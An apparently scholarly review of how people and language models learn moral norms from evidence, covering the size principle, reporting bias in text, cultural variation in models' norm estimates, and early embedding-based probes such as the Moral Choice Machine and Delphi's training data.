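The figure of 64 to 1 depends on the child seeing a random sample of violations. Suppose instead that people report allowings a tenth as often as doings. If the wide rule is true, the child will hear about ten doings for every allowing, so each reported violation has a 10/11 chance of being a doing. Under the narrow rule that chance is 1. Each doing now favours the narrow rule by only 11/10, and six of them favour it by

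1.1⁶ ≈ 1.8

or about 1.8 to 1. This is hardly evidence at all, but a learner that ignores the selection will still calculate 64 to 1.

Such a learner will often be wrong. If the wide rule is true, there is a 56% chance that the first six reports will all be doings. The error grows with each further doing. After 20 in a row, the learner's odds in favour of the narrow rule exceed a million to one, when they should be below 7 to 1. One clear report of a forbidden allowing would refute the narrow rule, but a learner built to tolerate a few errors in its data might treat it as one. If people never report allowings, no number of doings is evidence for either rule.

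To make the correction, a learner has to know how often people report each kind of violation, and it may not be able to work this out from the reports alone. If all six reported violations involve doing something rather than allowing it to happen, the learner can't tell from them whether people permit allowing it or just don't talk about it. This matters because, as May points out, many ordinary wrongs are omissions or unintended effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Corpus studies can measure how selectively people write about such things.

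Human learners partly solve the problem by asking why a teacher chose particular examples. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told adults about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules, neither of which mentioned the green barn. When the rules allowed mice into the red and yellow barns, participants thought the green barn was off limits, rating a visit 1.9 out of 6 for permissibility. When the rules banned mice from those barns, the rating was 5.7. The participants' inference makes sense if the teacher knows all the rules and states the most informative ones. People who write anecdotes on the internet are not trying to list everything that is forbidden, so a learner that treated them as teachers would read too much into what they leave out.

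Partington and colleagues directly tested how people draw conclusions from a sample of violations. They showed 480 adults an invented island, in most cases shared by two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. In a video, four members of one group had something in common, such as wearing ribbons, and each was labelled as breaking a rule. The same proportion of the other group wore ribbons, and participants judged whether one of those wearers was breaking the rule too. The smaller the group in the video, the more strongly the size principle favours a rule for that group alone. If the group makes up a fifth of the island, the four examples favour that rule over an island-wide one by 5⁴, or 625, to 1.

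| Share of the island in the group shown breaking the rule | Predicted rate of applying the rule to the other group | Adults' actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers moved in the direction the formula predicts, but by much less. Seven- and eight-year-olds were also more likely to infer a rule for one group when that group was small, while five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a prior in favour of inclusive rules. But if the adults' rates reflect how strongly they believed in an inclusive rule, no single prior fits the results. The prior would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 in the top row and only about 2 to 1 in the bottom row. People seem to give each example less weight than the formula does, which would be sensible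 if they suspected that the experimenters had chosen the examples.

Research outside morality is also divided on how closely people follow the size principle. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for it across many different datasets. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously*, a study of patterns in strings of syllables, found that a rule's specificity did not seem to affect how easily people learned it. The mathematics is sound when its assumptions hold, but it may not describe how people think.

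### Learning what rules are usually like

A learner can also use what it knows about other rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argued that the size principle could explain how children learn narrow rules from little evidence. After seeing a single violation in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, participants in that research inferred that the rule was act-based, so that it prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. With the sizes assumed above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so participants must have had some prior expectation.

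Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that this expectation is an overhypothesis, a learned belief about what the members of a category are generally like. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the idea with bags of marbles. Someone who has emptied several bags and found that each held marbles of only one colour can draw one marble from the next bag and predict the rest. Likewise, if 19 of every 20 rules a child has learned are act-based, the child starts with odds of 19 to 1 that a new rule is act-based too, and one example then raises the odds to 38 to 1.

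If the expectation is learned, different experience should change it, and Ayars and Nichols found this in three studies. In the first, participants who learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome were more likely than those who learned three act-based rules to think that a new rule prohibited allowing. In the second, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In the third, participants who saw examples of laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely than those who saw act-based laws to think that a new rule covered accidents. The studies show that evidence can shift people's expectations about rules, but not that children first acquired those expectations from evidence, which is what people who think the expectations are innate dispute.

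Overhypotheses would help a language model with norms that people rarely write about, since it could fill gaps with what it has learned from better-documented norms. But they would also spread the effects of selective reporting. If writers generally neglect omissions, a model may learn that rules are usually act-based and wrongly apply this to duties of care.

### Moral change

May accepts much of Nichols's account but thinks it relies too heavily on testimony. In the theory, the evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which "isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics". Even for children, the account seems incomplete, because parents say "don't lie" but rarely specify the exceptions. May suggests that children work these out partly by noticing that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

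May's main example of what the theory misses is the rapid change in Americans' attitudes towards gay people. The change happened across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so it was not mainly caused by progressive parents teaching their children new rules. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved and respected children, friends and colleagues who then came out as gay. They found they could not consistently accept a daughter's relationship while condemning others like it. Many came to accept gay people in general to resolve this conflict, not because they had discovered an error in their sample of other people's verdicts.

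*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which people's moral values can change. In the model, a moral theory is a set of weights on principles for valuing other people, such as how much a stranger's welfare counts compared with a relative's. Learners infer other people's weights from their choices and judgements, then adjust their own in two ways. In external alignment, learners move towards the values of the people they care about. Across generations this tends to average out a society's values, so it cannot explain where new moral ideas come from. In internal alignment, learners change their weights to fit their feelings about particular individuals. Someone who becomes fond of one outsider may come to value that outsider's whole group.

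This partly answers May, because it shows that a theory of statistical learning can include consistency reasoning. But internal alignment needs the learner's own attachment to someone as an input, and that attachment is not anyone's verdict. Consistency alone also does not determine which belief should change. A parent who notices the conflict could resolve it by rejecting the daughter, as some parents have.

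A language model has no daughter, but its training text includes many accounts by parents who changed their minds and explained why. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues list stories among the things that can prompt internal alignment in people, and a model might learn this pattern of argument from such accounts. A good test would be whether it applied the pattern to a group that is still treated badly in its training text.

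### What a model trained on verdicts estimates

Delphi, the system trained on human moral judgements, had only text, without the tone, context and relationship that accompany the corrections children receive. Talat and colleagues describe its training data as pairs (s, j) of a written situation s and a person's judgement j of it. They assume that training maximised the sum of log p(j | s) over all the pairs, or something similar. This is the prediction objective used in pretraining, applied only to the judgement.

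Suppose that 100 people judge the same white lie and 70 call it wrong. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of q, its average loss on these judgements is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the model therefore learns how likely the sampled population is to give each judgement. A model that outputs 0.7 still has the lowest loss if the 70 people are mistaken. The result also depends on who is in the sample, and Talat and colleagues criticise Delphi's data on this point.

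This objective cannot use the size principle, because it scores only the judgement given the situation. The model does not have to predict which situations will come up, so it learns nothing from the absence of allowings in the data. Pretraining on whole texts does require the model to predict the situations. If a model assigns probability one half to a reported violation being an allowing, it incurs an extra loss of log 2 for each doing in the data, compared with a model that predicts only doings. After six doings the extra loss is log 64, which is the size principle in another form. But the model is learning to predict what people report, so prediction alone does not correct for what they leave out.

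Talat and colleagues conclude that we cannot reasonably expect a model like Delphi to do more than mimic the population that supplied its data. This is too strong as a general claim about learning by imitation. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on chess games between players rated at most 1000, and the best model played at a rating of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues also proved when a model can beat its best teacher. A model that exactly matches the mixture of its teachers' choices will, on average, score only as well as its average teacher, so it cannot beat the best one. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours the most probable answers, can change this result. Near zero, the model always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Players make different mistakes, so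 the vote cancels many of them out. The improvement depends on this variety. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less diverse data.

Suppose that moral questions have right answers. A model that always gives the most common answer will then avoid errors that people make separately, but reinforce errors that most of them share. If 60% of people get each of a set of cases right and the rest err through haste or self-interest, this model will be right every time, while a model that samples its answers in proportion to theirs will be right 60% of the time. But in a case where 70% of people share a prejudice, the model that gives the most common answer will always be wrong, and the sampling model will be wrong 70% of the time.

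In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, because an ox has one weight that anyone can check. Philosophers who believe in moral facts would dispute this. But even if there are moral facts, averaging people's verdicts would not cancel out an error that most of them share. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe.

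### Moral luck

A model may not deserve credit for giving the right verdicts. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that when a system learns its norms only from data, its true moral beliefs are a matter of luck. It would believe that cruelty is wrong only because its data happened to support that view, and different data would have led it to believe the opposite. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, and many deny that a belief true by luck counts as knowledge. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. It picked up racist and misogynistic claims, and Microsoft took it down the day it was released.

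Models trained only on old texts show how much a model's output depends on its training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. When the researchers gave the smaller model the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a stock antisemitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is a single sample, and the prompt named the topic. Given a neutral opening, a larger model wrote a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports more broadly that a model of classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

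Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people talk to either a current model or one trained on text from before 1930. Participants also tried to predict whether their model would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Those who had the model trained on older text became less inclined than the others to see the past as more moral than the present. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people at the time believed. This limitation doesn't affect Olson's argument, which requires only that a model's verdicts depend on its training text.

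The same is true of people. A child of Roman slaveholders would probably have grown up thinking slavery normal. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a whole age may share a belief that nobody could escape without "an extraordinary effort of genius and courage". If depending on one's teachers rules out moral knowledge, most people have had very little of it. The argument from luck therefore shows a limit of learning from testimony, for children as well as neural networks.

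Olson's remedy is to give the machine moral first principles, such as the worth of a human being, and have it check what it learns against them. But the machine would then depend on the people who chose the principles. Olson admits that encoded principles may be just as empirical as learned ones, but replies that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society.

Olson also proposes a test in which researchers train a system on ordinary moral judgements, then on a second set with the judgements reversed, and ask it the same questions before and after. A system with real moral knowledge should give up a dress code when the data change but continue to condemn hitting people with a bat. The test would measure resistance to bad data, which is useful in a machine that strangers can retrain, but it would not show that the system has moral knowledge. A system that had firmly learned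 the ethics of Roman slaveholders would also pass if it still approved of slavery after retraining, unless the examiners already knew that slavery was wrong.

A system can also learn to tell morals from conventions without built-in principles. Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics* that people use consensus as evidence of whether a moral claim is true universally or only relative to something, such as a culture. May compares this to a child in Australia who thinks July is a winter month everywhere until films show people elsewhere treating it as summer. A statistical learner could use agreement and disagreement in the same way. But in a society where everyone accepted slavery, it would conclude that slavery was universally permissible.

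People can correct what they were taught by noticing an inconsistency, as the parents of gay children did, or by seeing how their decisions turn out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants a series of dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. Over 13 choices, they shifted towards whichever strategy had produced better results. A model trained only to predict text makes no decisions whose consequences it could learn from, though its training text describes how other people's decisions turned out.

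The objections of Olson and of Talat and colleagues apply most strongly to a model trained only on pairs of situations and verdicts, which contain neither consequences nor reasons. Ordinary prose contains both, as well as the views of people who dissented from their own society. Nineteenth-century American writing, for example, includes abolitionists' pamphlets and slaveholders' replies, but a model trained on it would be rewarded equally for predicting either.

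## What written text leaves out

Ordinary prose contains reasons, consequences and dissent, but its writers chose what to include. Few people have ever written that they waited their turn at the bakery. If a model trained on such prose learns the norm of waiting one's turn, it has to learn it from something other than accounts of people following it.

### Why people omit the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow a maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who mentions meeting "a man with two legs" breaks the maxim, and the listener wonders why the speaker mentioned the legs. People therefore rarely state facts that everyone knows.

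In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), the computer scientists Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated the resulting reporting bias by looking up how often words and phrases appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| won the race | 66,011 |
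| was on time | 23,997 |
| lost the race | 10,430 |

Anyone who took these counts as a measure of how often things happen would conclude that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, made a similar mistake when it inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time.

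Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people are more likely to report something the less they expect it and the more they care about it. Moral breaches are usually both unexpected and important to people, which makes them more likely to be reported. The closest example to a norm in the table is punctuality, with lateness mentioned 15 times as often as being on time. The researchers had no figures for how often people really are late, so this shows only what people choose to write about. Stigma may also affect what people report, since winning a race is mentioned six times as often as losing one, even though most races have at least as many losers as winners. People who cheat on their taxes have a stronger reason to keep quiet than people who lose races, so a breach with no angry witness may rarely be written about.

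### What a complaint about a queue reveals

Suppose, for example, that people wait their turn in a queue 10,000 times and someone writes about one of those times. People also jump the queue 100 times, and someone writes about five of those times. Violations of the queuing norm are then 1% of events (100 out of 10,100) but 83% of mentions (five out of six).

The distortion has a simple form:

odds of a violation in text = real odds × (reporting rate for violations ÷ reporting rate for compliance)

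In this example, the real odds of a violation are 1 to 100. Writers report one violation in 20 and one act of compliance in 10,000, so the second factor is 500 and the odds in text are 5 to 1. As with the scope of a rule, a learner can correct for this only by knowing the reporting rates. A learner who saw only the six mentions, five of them violations, would think queue-jumping was normal.

The five complaints are still very informative about what their writers disapprove of. If one of them reads "He walked straight to the front and nobody said a word", the writer plainly thinks that he should have waited and that somebody should have objected. One such sentence is good evidence that the norm exists, however rare or common the offence. So text can be a good source on what people disapprove of even when it is a bad source on how they behave, and knowing what they disapprove of is more useful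 for learning morality.

Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal unstated facts. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two. An apology for being late makes sense only if people are supposed to be on time.

Complaints also reveal little about norms that nobody breaks or breaches too small to mention, and they tend to leave out exceptions. When a customer lets a parent with a screaming baby go ahead in a queue, nobody has a grievance, so perhaps nobody writes about it. A learner could find out from complaints that people must wait their turn and still not know when it is fine to go first.

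Complaints may also give a false picture of what usually happens to offenders. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models predicted more punishment and intervention in response to norm violations than people did. Reporting bias could produce this pattern, since people are more likely to write about a shouting match in a queue than a sigh, but so could post-training.

### Measurements on language models

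A model that merely copied the frequencies in its corpus would inherit all these distortions. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 did better. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They then looked at the scores the models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___".

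Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. By this measure, simple word counts diverged from reality by 2.94, RoBERTa by 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 by 3.77. The models gave better estimates than the counts for some everyday actions, such as eating, but they exaggerated rare events even more than their corpus did. BERT greatly overestimated how often people die, possibly because its training data included Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people.

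The models also had trouble with sentences that should have helped them. Shwartz and Choi gave five models an event and two possible effects, and asked which effect was more plausible. One version of the test also had them score sentences in which the expected effect surprisingly failed to happen, such as a girl who finds a bug in her cereal and somehow does *not* lose her appetite. Adding these sentences lowered accuracy for four of the five models, apparently because they gave too little weight to the word "not". A model with that weakness would miss much of what a complaint implies.

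Colour is a cleaner test, because people can say what colour things are. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. Bananas are usually yellow, but in Google's collection of digitised books "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". The predictions of text-only models correlated on average at about 0.63 with the colours in the books, but only at 0.40 to 0.43 with the crowdworkers' answers. The models did worst on objects with one typical colour, which writers seldom mention. A model trained on pictures as well as words did better, and Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias "inherently limits text-only training".

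The conclusion held for about a year, until Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested much larger models on the same objects. These models had also learned only from text. The table gives the share of objects for which each method picked the most typical colour.

| Method | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
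| Counting colour words in books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa (335 million weights) | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3 (about 175 billion) | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 64.9% | 80.8% |

GPT-3 and PaLM were given five worked examples first, whereas the RoBERTa figure comes from the earlier study, which counted the best of several prompts for each object. That difference cannot explain the whole gap, because accuracy also rose steadily with size within each family of models. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the book counts. The researchers examined ten mistakes in PaLM's answers about single-colour objects and found only one clear error, in which it gave red as the colour of picnic baskets.

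Liu and colleagues could not say how the larger models got the usual colours right. The counts covered only colour words right next to the object's name, so the models may have memorised longer passages that give the usual colour, or learned that "most bananas are" introduces a typical fact. Either way, they got the answer from text, so the limit applied only to small models.

Models' knowledge of events shows a similar trend. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models gave a plausible sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with the roles swapped. Five models chose correctly 93% to 98% of the time when the swap described something impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". When it described something merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored 74% to 84%, compared with 95% for people. The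 gap narrowed as models grew but did not close. The unlikely swaps are the better comparison for morals, because breaking a norm is almost always possible and often just unusual.

The newest study in this line, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), examined the captions that teach models to connect pictures with words. People writing captions rarely mention where things are in relation to each other, how many there are, what came before or after, or what is missing from the scene. In one collection of two billion captions, only about 0.1% contained usable information about spatial relations. Across 32 versions of an openly available model, more data and computing power did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning. The models got better at handling "not", but so slowly that reaching human level would take an impractical amount of computing.

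Kamath and colleagues explain that colour is easier because black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can pool what it learns from both, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Moral norms could resemble either case. Pushing into a queue and interrupting a speaker look quite different, but writers call both of them rude, so text links them in a way that pictures do not. Several proprietary models also scored far higher than the open ones on most of the tests, but it is hard to say why because their makers do not reveal the training data.

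The same study shows that people often leave things out from habit. Given a standard instruction to caption 100 photographs, people mentioned something absent in 2% of captions and something earlier or later in another 2%. When the instruction asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, which people can put into words but leave unsaid because they see no need to say it. It does not support the claim that some knowledge cannot be put into words at all.

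Nearly all of these measurements concern colours, events and pictures. They show that a model can sometimes recover what writers leave out. But the right moment to let someone ahead in a queue is harder to establish than the colour of a banana, so evidence about norms has to come from asking people about them.

### Norms that vary between countries

For the United States, a well-documented society, the evidence goes against the critics. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models came closer to Americans' average judgements of everyday scenarios than most of the human participants did. The result is a little less surprising because the target was an average, which gives a model trained on many people's opinions an advantage over a person with only their own. But the models had still somehow picked up norms that are mostly unwritten.

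Other societies are a harder test, because English-language text contains less about them and foreigners wrote some of it. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used two international surveys, of 55 and 40 countries, on topics such as divorce, abortion and political violence. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In [country] getting a divorce is", and compared the probability it gave to "ethical" with the probability it gave to "unethical". When no country was named, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with the moral ratings of a group of English speakers. When countries were named, the scores correlated at 0.41 with the larger survey. Some of the drop is because the survey topics were harder, since the English speakers had mostly rated things that few people dispute, such as killing. The scores were also more accurate for rich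 Western countries than for the rest.

For countries outside the rich West, GPT-3 treated political violence, wife-beating and parents beating children as more acceptable than people there said they were. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text tends to associate political violence with non-English-speaking countries. If so, the model took frequent mentions of an act as a sign that people approve of it, which is the mistake in the queue example. Foreign news reports would encourage this mistake, because they describe the violence and often leave out the neighbours' disgust.

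Later models had mixed results. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with about 20 models. Many had correlations near zero or below, while GPT-4o reached 0.50 on the larger survey and 0.62 on the other. Political violence again produced the largest errors. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a rating directly because its maker does not release the probabilities they used for most other models, so part of its lead may come from this difference in method.

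These correlations can also overstate a model's cultural knowledge, because they pool topics and countries. People in most countries think worse of stealing than of divorce, and a model that reproduced only this shared ranking, without any differences between countries, would still score fairly well. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) examined these differences and found that models understated them. On sex before marriage, for example, the variance between countries was 0.219 in the survey and 0.008 in the answers of an older model, GPT-2 Large. Models trained on several languages were not convincingly better.

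*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, which placed 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in 10 situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating. They scored the estimates for each scenario separately, so that a model could not score higher by knowing which behaviours people dislike everywhere.

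| Model | Size of estimated differences between societies, as a share of the real ones | Correlation with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as people's survey answers did, and only weakly matched which societies were stricter about what. Avoiding extreme numbers doesn't explain this, because within a single society the models' ratings were more spread out than people's. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, but not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

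The models did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people objected to the behaviour as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, as reporting bias would predict. For example, travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few writers explain where it is rude to read a newspaper. The researchers did not count such passages in any corpus, so this explanation remains a guess.

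### Thin coverage and outside views

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compared how many training documents mention each of 110 cultures with how many of that culture's foods and clothes a model had memorised. For food, the rank correlation was 0.67. For clothing, the model had memorised nothing for 65 of the cultures, and in those cases it tended to name items from other cultures instead. If the same is true of norms, a model that lacks text about a society would attribute to it the norms of better-documented societies, making societies look more alike than they are.

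How well text covers a country seems to depend more on wealth and internet use than on whether the country is Western. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often had more factual knowledge about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports smaller errors for countries that are richer and have more internet use, though these two factors explained at most 27% of the variation. Eriksson and colleagues also found smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once they accounted for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. Thin coverage and unusual norms overlap as explanations, because a model trained on little text about a country would fall back on typical norms and make its largest errors where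 the actual norms are unusual.

Ramezani and Xu also raise the possibility that text about a country exists but expresses an outsider's view. Asking a model in the local language is a rough check, since it might draw out what local writers have said. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) put moral cases to models in nine languages. The ratings did not differ more between languages on 15 cases that depend on local institutions than on nine control cases. However, many languages are spoken in several countries, so a language is a poor stand-in for a set of institutions.

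Eriksson and colleagues also prompted the models in local languages for 16 societies, and the models' estimates improved modestly. The clearest comparison was between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire but given different ratings. None of the four models reproduced this difference in English or Arabic. The experiment cannot establish whether the models had not learned the difference from their training text or the researchers' questions failed to elicit it.

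## Experiments that drew moral judgements from text, 2019 to 2025

Researchers can now ask a model how Algerians feel about kissing in public, but the first programs they searched for moral judgements could not answer questions. Those programs turned a word or sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places items with similar meanings close together. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed that such embeddings contain human stereotypes, including ones about which jobs suit women, though nobody had put them there deliberately. If embeddings could acquire prejudices from text, they might also acquire moral norms.

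### The Moral Choice Machine

*The Moral Choice Machine* (Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, 2019) looked for moral norms with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns any sentence into 512 numbers. The encoder had learned from forums, question-and-answer sites, news pages and Wikipedia, plus some labelled data. The researchers encoded a question such as "Should I murder people?" and the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not", then checked which answer's numbers were closer to the question's.

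They measured closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score for an action is

bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

where q is the question, a is the "yes" answer and b is the "no" answer. If "yes" had a similarity of 0.3 to the question and "no" had 0.8, the score would be −0.5. The researchers averaged each action's scores over ten questions, such as "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", so that no single wording decided the result.

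To choose the actions, the researchers took about 20,000 verbs and measured how close each one lay to lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, using separate embeddings that another program had learned from Google News. They kept the 50 most pleasant verbs and the 50 most unpleasant. The table gives some of the moral scores.

| Pleasant verb | Score | Unpleasant verb | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| smile | 0.348 | murder | −0.515 |
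| celebrate | 0.264 | poison | −0.520 |
| hug | 0.233 | rot | −0.551 |
| brunch | 0.225 | slander | −0.600 |
| gift | 0.186 | harm | −0.730 |

The two groups differed clearly, with average scores of −0.007 and −0.369. The dividing line between them was about −0.2 rather than zero, so the encoder seems to have placed most questions a little closer to "no", whatever the action.

The order within the groups is less convincing. "Rot" scored lower than "murder", although rotting is disgusting, not wrong. The unpleasant verbs also included "stink" and "exculpate" (to clear someone of blame). Jentzsch and colleagues think "exculpate" was on the list because its meaning relates to wrongdoing. Kambhampati warned of this kind of mistake in the skin-cancer example.

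Their main statistical result was a correlation of 0.73 between the verbs' moral scores and their pleasantness in the Google News embeddings. Both measures came from text, and nobody had rated the verbs for right and wrong. Leaving out all the verbs in the middle also tends to raise a correlation. The result shows that two programs trained on different texts gave broadly similar scores for how nice the verbs are, which is only weak evidence that either had learned any morality.

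Single verbs also leave out most of the context that moral judgement depends on, such as whether "killing" refers to time or to people. The 2019 paper gave only a few examples with more context. When the question was what to put in a toaster, "bread" had a similarity of 0.62, "old pizza" 0.49 and "my hamster" 0.39. The order is right, but the scores don't show that putting a hamster in a toaster is forbidden. For the question "What is good behaviour?", the best answer, "Love your parents", had a similarity of only 0.29, which is lower than the hamster's, so no fixed cut-off would work for both questions.

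Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *The Moral Choice Machine*, tested phrases as well as verbs and found that "kill time" had a positive score and "kill people" a negative one. They also retrained the encoder on different collections of text, including books from 1510 onwards, recent news, religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries, and the moral scores changed with the collection. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers kept the questions the same and changed only the text. At least part of each score must have come from the text and not from the test's design.

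### A moral direction in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a single direction in a model's embeddings that runs from wrong to right. This was a simpler approach than the Moral Choice Machine, which needed a pair of answers for every question. They used a version of BERT trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia.

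They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into several question templates, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the embeddings for each verb. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which a set of points differs most. If m is a vector of length one in that direction and u is the embedding of any new phrase, the phrase's moral score is

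score(u, m) = u · m

which measures how far the phrase lies along the direction. The researchers divided every score by the size of the score for "kill people", so that the results ran from −1 to 1.

The first direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the verbs. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the same method gave 12.11% for the first direction and 7.86% for the second. The researchers concluded that BERT had a clearer moral direction and that better language models might have clearer ones still. However, they had chosen verbs that people strongly approve or disapprove of, along with some neutral ones, so it is not surprising that approval was the main difference among them. They still needed to test the method on new phrases and compare the results with human opinion.

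For that comparison, 29 students answered yes or no to 117 moral questions. Most questions added context to a verb, as in "love my parents", and this context significantly changed the students' answers. A second, international group answered questions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. BERT's scores correlated strongly with the answers of both groups. Nobody had trained BERT on moral verdicts, so these correlations are evidence that its scores reflected moral opinions learned from ordinary prose.

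BERT's scores did not always match the views of people in general. It gave "having a gun" a low score in every context the researchers tried. People were divided even about having a gun for self-defence, although the students, who lived in one region, tended to disapprove of having a gun, in line with BERT's scores. Schramowski and colleagues also used the scores to steer another model, GPT-2, away from toxic text, which worked better than earlier methods. They stressed that the scores describe the opinions of whoever wrote the training text and that nobody should take them as advice.

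A single direction is probably too simple to describe how language models represent moral information. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) used the same analysis to look for information about wellbeing, rather than right and wrong, in newer models. A weighted sum of the top 10 to 50 principal components often matched the best results at the time without any extra training of the models, but the information was apparently spread over many directions.

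### How Delphi learned

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington developed Delphi by training a model on people's moral verdicts, rather than looking for moral opinions that a model already had. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues first described the system in a 2021 preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, which they revised the following year. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in 2025.

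Their training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Entries in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts, labelled for offensiveness | 28,000 |
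| ETHICS | Everyday situations with a clear verdict | 21,000 |

A fifth dataset, Scruples, supplied pairs of actions for a mode in which Delphi labelled the worse of two actions, but the journal version of the Delphi paper omits this mode. The ETHICS dataset, described in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, covers justice, wellbeing, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. Delphi's training data included only short scenarios from the commonsense part of ETHICS.

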